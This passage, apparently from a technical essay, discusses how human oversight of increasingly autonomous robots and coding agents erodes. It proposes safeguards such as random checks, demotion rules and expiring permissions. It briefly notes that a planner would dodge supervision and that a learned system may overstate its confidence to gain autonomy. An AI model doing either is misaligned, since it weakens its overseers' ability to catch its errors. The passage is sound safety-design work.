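However, a person needs a reason to reset a permission, and someone who has stopped watching the robot is less likely to find one. Waymo's cars made their mistakes on public roads, where police and other drivers could see them. When a robot works alone in a warehouse at night, nobody may notice its mistakes until something breaks.

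A reset can also be short-lived. If the owner removes the permission but leaves the old labels in place, the robot will still predict few objections and may soon ask for the permission back. The owner could then restore it with one careless approval. Designers should therefore discard the old labels, or give them less weight, whenever a person withdraws a permission.

The proof of level-safety doesn't cover an owner who changes their mind either, because it assumes that the set of levels they would allow is fixed. If the owner becomes more cautious, they may no longer allow a level that they used to, but gated exploration will leave it in the profile.

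### How supervisors lose skill and attention

In 1983 Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and situational awareness decline. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Supervisors lose skill because they lack practice, and they lose vigilance because a reliable machine gives them almost nothing to respond to. A CAS could make the loss of skill worse because it keeps the easy manoeuvres and hands over the difficult ones. A driver who has not made an ordinary turn for weeks may have to take over at a crowded junction.

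The cost of 11 for human control in the single-action example assumes that the person always succeeds. If an out-of-practice driver had a collision costing 500 in one handover out of 50, the average cost would be 21. The robot would have to observe many handovers before its estimate of the person's driving reflected such a rare event.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that something similar is happening to people who supervise AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. People who start out with agents may never acquire the expertise to check them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, since companies train models on human feedback and poor oversight could degrade that training.

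A CAS has its own, smaller feedback loop. If a person approves the robot's actions without paying attention, and the robot consults them less often as a result, the person also gets less practice at judging those actions.

This position paper combines findings from several fields, many of them about writing and programming. It makes a good case that the mechanism is real, but it is weaker evidence of how far supervision of any particular system has declined, because measuring that would require testing the same supervisors over months or years.

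### Erosion or a different form of oversight

In Anthropic's 2026 usage data for Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users, so the data do not show a simple decline in oversight.

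One explanation is that people change how they supervise. They stop approving each step and let the agent work until something looks wrong. In CAS terms, they move from verified to supervised autonomy. This could be an improvement, since people who answer dozens of prompts in a session tend to approve dangerous ones too.

The averages could have a less encouraging explanation. If sessions were equally long and nobody interrupted during full auto-approval, experienced users could still reach 9 per cent overall by interrupting 15 per cent of turns in their other sessions. Users who auto-approved everything would then not be supervising the agent at all. Experienced users also chose to keep using the agent, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

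An interruption also doesn't show that the user caught a mistake, since users may interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds. To tell whether oversight has eroded, researchers would need to measure how the share of serious errors that people stop changes with experience. If experienced users stop as large a share as new users while answering fewer prompts, their oversight has become more efficient.

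The optimistic explanation also suits programming better than driving. A programmer can often undo a bad edit ten minutes later, but a driver who notices a mistake while in the oncoming lane may have only a second or two to correct it. And a CAS can move beyond supervised autonomy to a level where nobody is watching. Time to intervene is also limited when a few people oversee many machines. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes among its concerns oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

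There is direct evidence that people pay less attention to approval prompts as a session goes on, but only indirect evidence that they supervise less over months. There is more reason for concern about robots that end up working unobserved, because nothing replaces the old oversight unless somebody designs a replacement.

### Safeguards

**Random supervised checks** would restore the missing evidence. A person would supervise a small, random share of the actions the robot would otherwise take alone. A separate program should select these actions, because the planner would avoid the added cost of supervision. In the single-action example, supervision adds 1 to the cost of an action, so checking one action in twenty adds an average of 0.05 per action, plus the cost of any overrides.

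Checking one action in twenty gives about 50 checks over 1,000 actions. If the person would now object to one action in ten, the chance that all 50 checks pass is about 0.5 per cent. If the person would object to one in a hundred, it is about 60 per cent. Checks therefore reveal a general decline sooner than a rare danger. Being confident that the collision risk is below 0.4 per cent requires about 730 clean runs, which would take about 14,600 actions at this rate.

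Checks also keep the supervisor in practice, especially if the person sometimes does the whole manoeuvre by hand. The supervisor needs enough warning before each check to look up and understand the situation. A robot with no one nearby would need a remote supervisor, whose time the company would have to budget for.

Under a **demotion rule**, the robot could lose permission to act alone after, for example, two or more overrides in its last 50 checks. Fifty checks would trigger this rule about 97 per cent of the time if the person would object to 10 per cent of actions, and about 9 per cent of the time if the person would object to 1 per cent. Because the rule counts only recent checks, a long run of unwatched trips cannot dilute the result.

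Removing a level never breaks level-safety, because the person still allows every level that remains. The robot can therefore give up a permission without asking, though it should need consent to get it back. Designers must leave it at least one level at which it can finish the job, and the change should wait until the current manoeuvre is over. They would also need to add collisions and near misses as signals, so that a serious one suspends the permission at once, regardless of the approval record.

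False alarms lead to some needless supervision. A robot that occasionally loses a permission by mistake will also never settle permanently at its competence, so designers would give up the strict form of the convergence guarantee. That guarantee is of little use anyway once the person's reactions change.

**Expiring permissions** don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so they are useful where regular checks are impractical. But they can create a lot of work. If each of the overtaking car's 150 state-action pairs had one permission that lapsed every three months, the driver would face 600 renewals a year. Re-earning each one with 19 clean supervised actions, as the limit in the overtaking simulation would require, would take 11,400 actions a year, and many drivers would soon renew without thinking.

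It would be better to set expiry dates only for high-stakes actions and to let autonomy for other actions expire after events that make old evidence doubtful, such as a software update, a new driver or the first frost. As with a reset, the old labels should lose weight at the same time.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend measures for supervisors, including interfaces that slow them down at important decisions and help them regain their grasp of the situation, training in recognising fatigue, and staff rotation to protect their attention. Rotation can relieve tired supervisors, but they still need practice to regain any skills they have lost.

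**Separating the system that acts from the one that rates confidence** matters most where a learned system gains from autonomy. A company can apply the same principle to its staff by letting only people whose pay does not depend on cutting supervision costs decide whether to expand a robot's permissions. Separation removes a motive for overstating confidence, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge. If neither the car nor the critic has a sensor that can detect black ice, even an impartial critic can rate the car's chances too highly.
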